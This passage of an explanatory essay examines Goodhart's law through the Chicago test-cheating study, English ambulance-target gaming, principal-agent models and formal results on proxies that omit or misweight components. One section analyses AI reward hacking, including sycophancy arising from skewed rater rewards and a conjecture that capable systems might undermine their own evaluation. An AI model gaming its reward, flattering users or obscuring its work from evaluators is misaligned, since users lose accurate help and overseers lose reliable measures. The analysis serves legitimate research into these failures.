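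3. Measure the prediction error on the altered data, and choose the coefficients that minimise it, together with any penalty on their size.

This restores accuracy, but the manipulation continues. In the first example, an applicant who reported honestly would get a prediction 1 too low, so everyone still spends 0.5 on exaggeration that achieves nothing. The statistician loses nothing from this waste, and so shrinks the coefficients less than would be best for society. Averaging two different rules reduces the waste, by as much as half if the rules use entirely different features.

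To use this procedure, the statistician must know how hard it is to manipulate the measure, and the simple corrections also assume that it is equally hard for everyone. If some applicants can exaggerate more easily than others, people with different true values can report the same figure. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences in how easily people can exaggerate make it impossible to eliminate the bias.

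### Cheating in Chicago schools

In 1996 Chicago's public school district started to hold schools and pupils accountable for results on a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and could be closed if it did not improve. Pupils in some grades now needed a minimum score to move up.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' answers or given pupils the correct ones. They searched pupils' answers to each question from 1993 to 2000, in more than 700,000 yearly pupil records, for two signs of cheating.

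The first sign was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils who have really learned something should keep more of their gains. The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can have an innocent explanation, so Jacob and Levitt examined how often the two occurred together. The signs were only slightly related among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, but large swings in scores were much more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. They extended the trend from the less suspicious classes to the most suspicious ones and counted the large swings in excess of that trend as cheating.

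They estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cut-offs. The true figure is probably higher, because their method detected less than 60% of simulated cases in which six answers were corrected for half of a class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who produced similar gains.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the original test. The average reading gain across all Chicago classes that year was 14.3 points. The retested classes had these results in reading, except that the figures for the randomly chosen classes combine reading and mathematics:

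| Type of class | Gain from 2001 to 2002 | Change on retest | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Randomly chosen | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The classes the method identified as most likely to have cheated lost more than half their gain, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching.

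Cheating also responded to incentives. After the reforms, it rose in low-achieving classes, where the threat to schools and pupils was greatest, but not in average or high-achieving ones. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two reforms raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. The overall rate of cheating was 1.1% by the strict definition Jacob and Levitt used here.

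Cheating probably explains only a small part of the rise in Chicago's scores. An earlier estimate by Jacob and Levitt, described in the Chicago Reporter, attributed at most 10% of the gains from 1993 to 1999 to cheating. The rest was not necessarily learning, because Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that schools also moved effort away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education.

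### The eight-minute ambulance target

From 2001, the English health service rated its local organisations, called trusts, from zero to three stars each year. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers of trusts with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how trusts responded.

One key target required ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40% of these calls in time. After the target became part of the star ratings, reported performance improved sharply, and by the end of 2002–03 the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

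Some of this improvement was false. Normally the number of calls declines gradually as response time increases. In some trusts the records had a spike at eight minutes and far fewer calls just after it, which implies that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in about a third of trusts.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how the inspectors tested for this. They fitted a trend to the number of calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. The shape of the distribution also helped to rule out innocent errors. One trust had spikes at every minute because staff had rounded the times they entered by hand.

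Other trusts met targets without falsifying times. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Surveys of patients also cast doubt on the official figures. In 2004–05, officials reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

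Bevan and Hood concluded that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine or how far harm elsewhere offset it. They proposed better auditing of the data, more in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about how and when inspectors would assess performance. They did not recommend abandoning targets, because the alternatives had their own problems.

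Bevan and Hamblin give stronger evidence that ambulance services really improved. According to the inspectors, corrections could have raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, compared with 26 of 31 in 2004–05. The share of less urgent calls reached within eight minutes, which did not count towards the ratings, hardly improved.

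Wales had the same target as England from 1999, and Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted it later, but only England used public star ratings. England met the 75% target on average from 2003, while the other three countries reached less than 60% of category A calls in time. The corrections at eight minutes can't explain a gap that large.

The 6% estimate does not cover every kind of gaming. A trust could also improve its percentage by moving slow responses out of category A, which would leave no spike at eight minutes. The share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that slow responses were moved in this way, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006 a government audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately and some had reclassified calls afterwards.

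Bevan and Hamblin see gaming as a drawback of any system strong enough to change behaviour. They argue that people probably won't take a target seriously if nobody has an incentive to game it, so its designers should plan from the start to detect gaming. They blame the government for failing to do this after inspectors had reported the problem.

Even accurately recorded times are only a proxy for saving lives. The government had estimated that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people a year who had heart attacks, but Bevan and Hamblin doubt the benefit was that large, given the gaming. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike, and one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had to wait for a vehicle that could take them there. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also measuring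 how often patients' hearts start beating again after cardiac arrest. If a trust's response times improved but this rate did not, auditors would have reason to investigate how the trust had achieved those times.

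## What happens to components the proxy leaves out

The hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling follow-up appointments, which did not count towards its rating. This kind of failure can happen when a proxy covers only part of the goal and time or money is limited, even if the measurements are accurate and nobody lies.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists studied this problem in employment long before AI researchers did. They call the person who wants something done the principal, and the person who does it the agent. In most earlier models, the agent had a single task, so paying more for results produced more work but also made the agent's income riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, so that pay also affected how the agent divided attention among them.

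Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to focus on the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

A fixed fee can be the best way to pay for work, even when one part of the work can be measured perfectly. Suppose a homeowner can measure how fast a contractor works but not how carefully, and work done without any care is worthless. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and finds an hour spent on care just as tiring as an hour spent on speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one division of those hours to another, so the homeowner can simply ask for the best one. With any bonus for speed, however small, the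 contractor earns more from every hour spent on speed, so he spends none on care and the work is worthless.

Most tasks don't compete this completely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder cases. Suppose a test measures the teaching of basic skills without error, nobody can measure the teaching of reasoning, and teachers do some of both without a bonus. Let B₁ and B₂ be the values of one more hour of basic skills and of reasoning. Let d be the hours of reasoning that a teacher drops for each extra hour of basic skills. The best bonus per hour of basic skills is then

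bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

If an hour of teaching either basic skills or reasoning is worth £20, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of reasoning (d = 0.5), the best bonus is £10. If it displaces a whole hour (d = 1), the best bonus is zero. But if pupils who know the basics are easier to teach, a teacher might add half an hour of reasoning for each extra hour of basic skills (d = −0.5), and the best bonus rises to £30. Noise in the test lowers the best bonus if teachers dislike risk.

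Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that contracts rewarding a worker for something other than the employer's objective generally don't produce the best incentives, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. How well these contracts work depends on how the measure relates to the objective. When the measure gives parts of the objective the wrong weight, the employer does best to weaken the incentive.

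Firms seem to behave as these models predict. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics companies, which sometimes employed their own salespeople and sometimes used independent representatives on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. In fast food, a franchisee who owned an outlet typically kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned outlet usually had no explicit incentive at all. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, and so has a reason not to damage it to raise this month's sales. This evidence is indirect because it shows how firms pay people, not what happens to neglected tasks.

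Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the tasks. If one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest, the firm can pay the first person by results without drawing effort away from the work that is hard to measure. That doesn't help when one person has to do both kinds of work, as a teacher usually does.

### Why full optimisation empties the omitted components

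A developer who writes a reward for an AI system is in much the same position as an employer who writes a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts leave things out mostly because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write, and that the same reasons apply to rewards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a general model. It has four parts:

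- **Components:** a list of numbers describes the state of the world, and the goal rises with each of them.
- **A cost limit:** each component uses up resources, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another.
- **Lower bounds:** each component has a minimum value.
- **A subset proxy:** the optimiser raises a function that increases with some of the components and ignores the others.

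If the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every component the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a component that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and a healthy community. The goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and community health is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, which is taken here to be the sum of the two. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of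 revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and community health, and none of the four can fall below zero. If it raises the first two equally and lowers the others equally when it has to, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and community health, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
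| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources, so it doesn't have to reduce anything. It then makes trades that also raise the goal, because revenue and engagement are still scarce. After the midpoint the trades get steadily worse. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the goal by 1.86.

Neth points out that the proof also applies when the proxy is only correlated with the goal, because it doesn't depend on people wanting the things the proxy includes. If the whole goal is pupils' knowledge, the proxy is test technique, and both take up lesson time, then fully optimising the proxy leaves no time for knowledge. This is true even if the two went together in every school observed.

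### When the goal ends up lower

Reducing the omitted components to their minimum doesn't always harm the goal. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. At the limit, each extra unit of y means one less unit of x, but y counts twice as much toward the goal, so the state with the least x and the most y is best for both the proxy and the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore rule out such cases with a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of the goal, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any one direction must lead to states that are either infeasible or below that level. The budget example fails this condition because one can raise y and lower x forever while the goal stays at 4.

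They prove that neglect can do unlimited damage if and only if compactness holds. Unlimited damage means that for any subset proxy, any component it omits and any level of the goal, however low, full optimisation eventually takes the goal to that level or below if the component's lower bound is low enough. Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of resources spent on a component adds less to the goal.

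Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong, and uses a small example to show it. There are two components, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the cost limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The goal is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The proxy is highest when y is 0 and x is about 4.25, so the goal's value ends at 4.25 wherever the optimiser starts.

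Starting at (3, 3), the goal falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting at (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases because it depends only on the goal and the cost limit, so it is too weak to distinguish starts where optimisation does harm from starts where it helps. The theorem only concerns what would happen if y could fall far enough. If the minimum for y were −10 instead of 0, the goal would end at about −5.7, because lowering y by ten more units would raise x by less than 0.1.

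Compactness is too strong a condition because no goal with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Suppose x + y is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with higher sums always getting higher values. The new goal ranks every pair of states as before, and optimising x from (3, 3) still makes things worse. But every state is now worth at least 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 that the resource limit allows is unbounded, because the definition ignores the lower bounds on x and y. Neth finds it implausible that proxies should fail only where there is no limit to how bad things can get.

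Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted component is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some omitted component is above its minimum, and every feasible state with that component at its minimum is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it eventually produces an outcome worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state has y = 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Squeezing the scale affects neither condition, because Actual Balance depends only on how the goal ranks states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

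In this example, maximising x leaves the true goal 2.4 units below its best value, so measuring y and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.4 units. Compared with doing nothing, maximising x loses 1.75 units when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). Someone who starts at (2, 2) and lacks the resources to measure y is therefore right to use the proxy.

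Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to explain. The theorem shows that full optimisation takes omitted components to their minimum, and under Actual Balance the result is worse than the present. The hard part is judging whether Actual Balance holds in a given case. It very probably does if a spaceship's designers leave out safety, since no gain in speed makes up for the crew's deaths. It may well not hold if a restaurant owner maximises profit and leaves out napkin quality.

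### AI systems with partial evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI and reach a stronger conclusion, that neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of a system's work has several dimensions.
- Evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The system's behaviour responds to evaluation.
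- The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- When a system can combine tools, pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality.

In their model, a trained system's behaviour partly follows the evaluation and partly follows the developer's goal, in a mixture set by a number λ between 0 and 1. A dimension with weight w in the goal and weight r in the reward has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

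The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one, because the reward adds to the effective weight of what it measures. Effort depends on how these ratios compare, so the unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they would under the true goal, and the total result is worse than it could have been.

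Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index. Suppose a chatbot's developer cares equally about user satisfaction, accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. Human raters reward pleasing answers too much and accurate ones too little, and they don't notice honesty about uncertainty at all. With λ at 0.5, and quality equal to the square root of effort, the model gives these results:

| Dimension | True weight | Reward weight | Distortion index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
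|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 73% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% | 33% |
| Honesty about uncertainty | 1 | None | 0.5 | 8% | 33% |

Total quality is about 9% below the best possible. The large share for satisfaction corresponds to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and Huang give a similar explanation for needlessly long answers.

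They also state that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. This is not always true, because effort depends on how the index compares with the others. If the chatbot's developer dropped satisfaction from both the goal and the reward, accuracy would still have an index of 0.75, but it would get 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%.

A developer can calculate the reward weights from a reward model before releasing a system, something employers can seldom do for the people they manage. The true weights are harder to find. Wang and Huang suggest asking experts and users, but these people can report only on qualities they have thought of, so the index helps least with omissions nobody has noticed.

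### More tools and less coverage

The fifth axiom concerns AI agents, systems that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. With T tools, Wang and Huang assume that the number of quality dimensions is at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. The dimensions then grow with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers approaches zero.

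Suppose evaluators can check five dimensions for every tool. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions, and the evaluators cover at most 91% of them. A hundred tools create at least 5,050 dimensions, and coverage is at most 10%. But if only a tenth of the pairs interact, 100 tools could create as few as 595 dimensions, and coverage could be as high as 84%. Wang and Huang don't estimate α, the share of pairs that interact, so their argument establishes that coverage falls as tools are added, but not how much coverage present systems lose.

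Their own model doesn't support their further conclusion that reward hacking gets steadily worse as tools multiply. If the evaluation covers nothing, every effective weight is 1 − λ times the true one, and the system divides its effort perfectly. This case corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage.

Low coverage can be nearly as harmless. With 100 equally important dimensions, λ at 0.5, reward weights equal to the true ones and the same square-root rule, measured dimensions get four times as much effort as unmeasured ones. Total quality is about 5% below the ideal when 50 dimensions are measured, 3.5% below when ten are, and 0.5% below when only one is. The loss is greatest when evaluators measure about a third of the dimensions, and shrinks as coverage falls below that.

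This reassurance holds only if the system gives the developer's goal considerable weight apart from the evaluation. If that weight is 1% instead of 50%, measuring one dimension out of 100 destroys about 80% of the possible quality. Wang and Huang's warning is therefore plausible for systems that optimize for little besides their evaluation.

So far, the evaluation has stayed fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would also start to weaken the evaluation by producing work that evaluators find hard to judge. They say they haven't proved this, and it requires assumptions that people could reasonably reject.

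### Whether evaluation always has too few dimensions

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher could deny. The second is the most doubtful, because an evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality does and still neglect nothing that matters. Suppose a person with ten bank accounts wants as much money as possible. Quality then has ten dimensions, one for each account, but the person needs to see only the total balance.

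The same is true of any goal in their model, where the developer's objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. A score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. They argue that one overall score could not cover everything, because it controls only one direction of change and leaves all the others free. But if the score equals the goal, small changes in those other directions don't affect the goal, so they don't need to be controlled.

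The proof relies on a narrower assumption, that some dimensions get no reward at all. This is often true. For example, human raters who read a chatbot's answer can't reward the security of code they don't inspect. But whether it's true depends on the particular evaluation, and it doesn't follow from evaluations being finite. An overall score can depend on every dimension but trade them off at the wrong rates, which is a different kind of failure.

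Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions also depends on who counts them. An analyst can always split a dimension, such as clarity into wording, structure and length, until there are more dimensions than measurements. The split matters only if the system can neglect one piece while improving the others.

### Components that rise together

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof also requires that the optimiser be able to lower an omitted component and use the freed resources for something else. Often nobody knows how to do that, because people and machines choose among a limited number of actions, most of which affect many components at once. For example, a school that can only give ordinary lessons can't easily raise test scores without also raising knowledge.

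A variant of Neth's example shows how much this matters. Suppose x and y are linked so that y can never be more than 1 below x. Maximising x then leads to about (3.74, 2.74), where the goal is 6.47, better than at either starting point and close to the best possible value of 6.64. If the link is looser and y can be up to 3 below x, the goal ends at about 5.3, worse than at the start (3, 3) but better than at the start (2, 2).

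Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the neglect, since effort on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. They add that some neglect remains as long as the link is imperfect, which fits the altered example, where 6.47 is still short of 6.64. But showing a small shortfall from the ideal is much weaker than showing the harm people usually associate with Goodhart's law.

English hospitals provide an example of a loose link between measured and unmeasured services, and English ambulance services provide an example of a tight one. Hospitals could easily give up follow-up eye appointments, which the ratings ignored, to make room for new appointments. The ratings also ignored less urgent ambulance calls, but response times for those calls held steady, presumably because it would have been hard to run a faster service for urgent calls and a slower one for the rest.

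The links between a proxy and the components it leaves out also weaken as optimisers find new methods. A school that discovers test drill can raise scores without teaching much, and a more capable AI system will presumably find more such methods. A proxy that was safe with a weak optimiser can therefore become harmful with a stronger one, unless the proxy also improves. Each component added to the proxy makes the omitted ones harder to neglect, because the optimiser must find a method that sacrifices them while improving every component in the proxy.

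### How far optimisation has to go

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. Neth accepts this limitation, since any prediction about speed would need further assumptions about the path it takes.

In the original example, suppose the optimiser starts at (3, 3) and leaves y alone until the cost limit forces a choice. The goal rises from 6 to 6.58, then falls back to 6 when x reaches 4. All of the net loss comes in the last quarter of a unit of x, as y falls from 2 to 0. From (2, 2), the goal climbs to 6 before it drops to 4.25. An optimiser too weak to push x past 4 would do no harm from either start. Because the loss comes late, changing the proxy along the way can also help, if someone notices in time.

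But the model doesn't guarantee that the goal improves at first. The optimiser could move directly from (3, 3) to (3.01, 0), which raises the proxy slightly and roughly halves the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an optimiser efficient if it never gives up more than it needs to for a given gain in the proxy, and their more hopeful results depend on either this assumption or keeping the omitted components constant. There is no particular reason to expect real optimisers to be efficient in this sense. Someone who clears a forest to build a road may fell more trees than the road needs if felling them costs nothing.

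Lower bounds matter in practice too. If a law kept y from falling below 3, maximising x from (3, 3) would end at the favourable value of 6.58. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers use rules and restrictions where they can't measure performance well. But to set such a minimum, someone has to know that y matters and be able to check it.

### When neglect does good

All these models assume that people want more of whatever the proxy leaves out. Stuart Armstrong questioned this assumption in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post that separates two claims. The first is that maximising a proxy raises the goal less than maximising the goal would, which is true of nearly any proxy by definition. The second is that optimising the proxy hard eventually makes the goal fall, and whether this is true depends on the goal.

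Armstrong's argument is a simple construction. Let U be a proxy and V a goal that roughly agrees with it under ordinary conditions but falls behind as U rises. Define another goal as

V′ = 2U − V

Under ordinary conditions V′ also agrees with U. But whenever V falls short of U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount. For someone whose goal was V′, optimising the proxy would give better results than expected. In Neth's example, with x as the proxy and x + y as the goal, V′ is x − y. A person with this goal dislikes y, and maximising x from (3, 3) raises V′ from 0 to 4.25.

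Such goals also occur in practice. A factory owner who minimises spending on fuel may also reduce air pollution without caring about it. Calling the omitted component clean air would restore the assumption that more is better, but clean air and fuel savings then increase together, so the model's cost limit no longer describes the situation. Armstrong's examples include cautious proxies, such as one that grows with the logarithm of the goal. When that proxy rises steadily, the goal rises faster and faster.

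We should therefore expect harm only if we have reason to think that people want the omitted features and that those features compete with the proxy for resources. We have such a reason for many human values. People already spend time and money keeping buildings safe, rivers clean and patients' follow-up appointments on schedule. These things would be much worse if nobody looked after them, and an optimiser that ignores them can use those resources for something else. A quantity that nobody has worked to raise, such as the number of round pebbles on a beach, is no more likely to fall than to rise.

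## Whether a complete list of components is enough

If a proxy does harm by leaving out things that people want, the natural remedy is to add them. AnthonyMouse suggested this in the spaceship discussion, and *Don't want Goodhart specify the variables more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for it at more length. Its example is an employee who earns a bonus for each car sold and therefore sells cars at a loss. If the employer had also rewarded profit, the employee would have had no reason to do this. On this view, people run into Goodhart's law mostly because they say "good" when they have several specific things in mind. The post recommends that they imagine how someone could do what they asked and still disappoint them, then add variables to rule that out.

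### Evidence that the list matters most

Research on prediction gives this view some support. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports an attempt to predict how highly professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students some years after admission. The predictors for the 111 students were an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although this comparison covered 23 students. A formula with weights fitted to the data reached a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, and one that weighted the three predictors equally reached 0.48.

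Equal weights can predict better than weights estimated from a small sample, because the estimated weights partly fit noise. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing the right variables and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

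If this carried over to optimisation, a designer who listed the right components could get by with rough weights.

### Four conditions

The argument that a complete specification escapes Goodhart's law needs four conditions:

1. The proxy includes every component of the goal.
2. The proxy trades components off against each other at the same rates as the goal.
3. The reading of each component is accurate in every state that the optimiser can reach.
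4. The readings stay accurate when people or machines act on them.

If all four hold, the argument succeeds, because the proxy equals the goal apart from a possible change of scale. The state with the highest M is also the state with the highest G, however strong the optimisation pressure. None of Garrabrant's four mechanisms can then operate. The regressional mechanism requires an error to select for, the extremal mechanism requires a region where the proxy is wrong, and the causal and adversarial mechanisms require an action that changes a component's reading without changing the component.

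A list satisfies only the first condition, and AnthonyMouse doubted that anyone could meet even that. Godelski's objection about measuring length concerns the third condition. The second condition can fail even if the list is complete and every measurement is perfect.

One reader of the LessWrong post raised a version of this problem. People might agree on nine variables and still miss a tenth that matters only in combination with an eleventh and a twelfth, which nobody had noticed because they rarely change. Missing these variables violates the first condition, but their combination would cause trouble even if all three were on the list.

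For example, suppose a spaceship's value is its speed multiplied by its safety, so that it is worthless if either is zero. The designers have five units of money to divide between the two. The best division is 2.5 units each, for a value of 6.25. Suppose the proxy instead adds speed and safety, and gives safety 1% more weight. The optimiser then spends all five units on safety, which leaves the ship with no speed and therefore no value.

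### Proxies that include everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in general. It starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but lets the proxy include every component. A tradeoff proxy is any continuous function that, like the goal, rises with each component, but it may trade components against each other at different rates than the goal does.

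Cross and colleagues assume that the feasible set, the combinations of components that resources and physical law allow, is bounded. Its Pareto frontier consists of the points where no component can rise without another falling. They prove that optimising some tradeoff proxy will bring the goal down to a given level or lower if and only if the goal is at or below that level somewhere on the frontier. The result holds in the limit of ever stronger optimisation, for every starting point and every method of optimising.

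One half of the proof shows that optimising a tradeoff proxy can't leave the goal below its lowest value on the frontier. From any point off the frontier, the optimiser could raise one component without lowering the others, which would raise the proxy. The proxy's maximum must therefore be on the frontier.

The other half constructs a bad proxy for any chosen frontier point. The combinations with at least as much of every component as the chosen point form a region with a corner at that point. Nothing else in this region is feasible, since otherwise the chosen point would not be on the frontier. A contour line can therefore bend around the corner and touch the feasible set only at the chosen point. A proxy with that contour has its maximum over the feasible set there.

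Cross and colleagues illustrate the result with an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so it can serve many poor meals or fewer good ones. Every efficient way of spending the budget lies on the frontier, including the one that serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Some tradeoff proxy is highest at that point, even though it always rises with satisfaction.

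The goal can fall to its lowest value in the feasible set only if the set has an unusual shape. Some point on the frontier must also be a point where no component can fall without another rising, like the far corner of a slanted diamond. At the other extreme, if a single state has the most of every component, that state is the entire frontier, and every tradeoff proxy leads to it. Cross and colleagues consider both cases unnatural, so in most situations wrong tradeoffs can do some damage but not the worst possible.

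### Why the shape of the feasible set matters

Suppose the goal is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, so the proxy includes both components but swaps their weights. Suppose also that neither component can be negative. Two different limits on resources then give very different results.

In the first case, a² + b² can be at most 25, so the feasible set is a quarter of a disc with radius 5. The proxy is highest when a is 2.24 and b is 4.47, which gives a goal value of 8.94. The best possible goal value is 11.18, so the wrong weights reduce it by a fifth.

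In the second case, a and b share a budget, so a + b can be at most 5. Moving a unit from a to b always raises the proxy by 1, so the optimiser moves every unit to b. The goal ends at 5, half of the possible 10.

The worst frontier point in both cases is a = 0 and b = 5, which is worth 5, so the theorem gives the same worst case for both sets. The sets differ in the shape of their frontiers. On the quarter-disc, giving up the last 0.1 of b makes room for almost a whole unit of a, so even a proxy that puts only a little weight on a leads the optimiser to keep some of it. On the budget, giving up 0.1 of b always makes room for exactly 0.1 of a.

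The following table gives the goal value that results from different proxies:

| Proxy | Quarter-disc | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (the goal itself) | 11.18 | 10 |
| 1.1a + b | 10.76 | 10 |
| a + 1.1b | 10.43 | 5 |
| a + 2b | 8.94 | 5 |
| a + 10b | 5.97 | 5 |
| b alone | 5 | 5 |

On the quarter-disc, the loss grows gradually as the weights get worse. On the shared budget, even quite inaccurate weights lose no value as long as a has a larger weight than b, but half the value is lost once b's weight is larger. The last row is a subset proxy, which omits a. With a shared budget, including a with a smaller weight than b is no better than omitting it.

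Armstrong describes this contrast in *When Goodharting is optimal*, a 2019 forum post. If the frontier is rounded, small errors in the proxy have small effects, but if it is flat, they can send the outcome to one end or the other. An extreme outcome is not always a large loss, because a small error in the weights can move the outcome from one end to the other only when the two ends are almost equally good. For example, if the goal were 1.1a + b and the proxy a + 1.1b, the optimiser would put the whole budget into b, but the goal would still reach 5 out of a possible 5.5.

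Armstrong also argues that people fear lopsided outcomes because their values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be much worse than one with both. Diminishing returns have the same effect as a rounded frontier if the proxy includes them. Suppose a and b again share a budget of 5, but the goal is 2√a + √b. With the proxy √a + 2√b, the optimiser puts 1 unit into a and 4 into b, and the goal reaches 4 out of a possible 5, the same 80% as on the quarter-disc. With the proxy a + 2b, which leaves out diminishing returns, the optimiser puts all 5 units into b and the goal reaches only 2.24.

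With a complete list, the optimiser reaches a point on the frontier, where no component can be improved without worsening another. This is an advantage, but that point can still be worse for the goal than the starting point. If a and b both start at 2, the goal starts at 6. Optimising a + 2b raises the goal to 8.94 on the quarter-disc but lowers it to 5 on the budget.

### Why rough weights predict better than they optimise

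This explains why Dawes's result doesn't carry over. How well wrong weights work depends on how the components vary together. If a and b have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between 2a + b and a + 2b is

(4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ)

When a and b are unrelated, the scores before and after swapping the weights have a correlation of 0.8, so the swap does little harm to predictions. This correlation rises to 0.93 when the correlation between a and b is 0.5, but it falls to zero when a and b have a correlation of −0.8, and to −1 when they have a correlation of −1.

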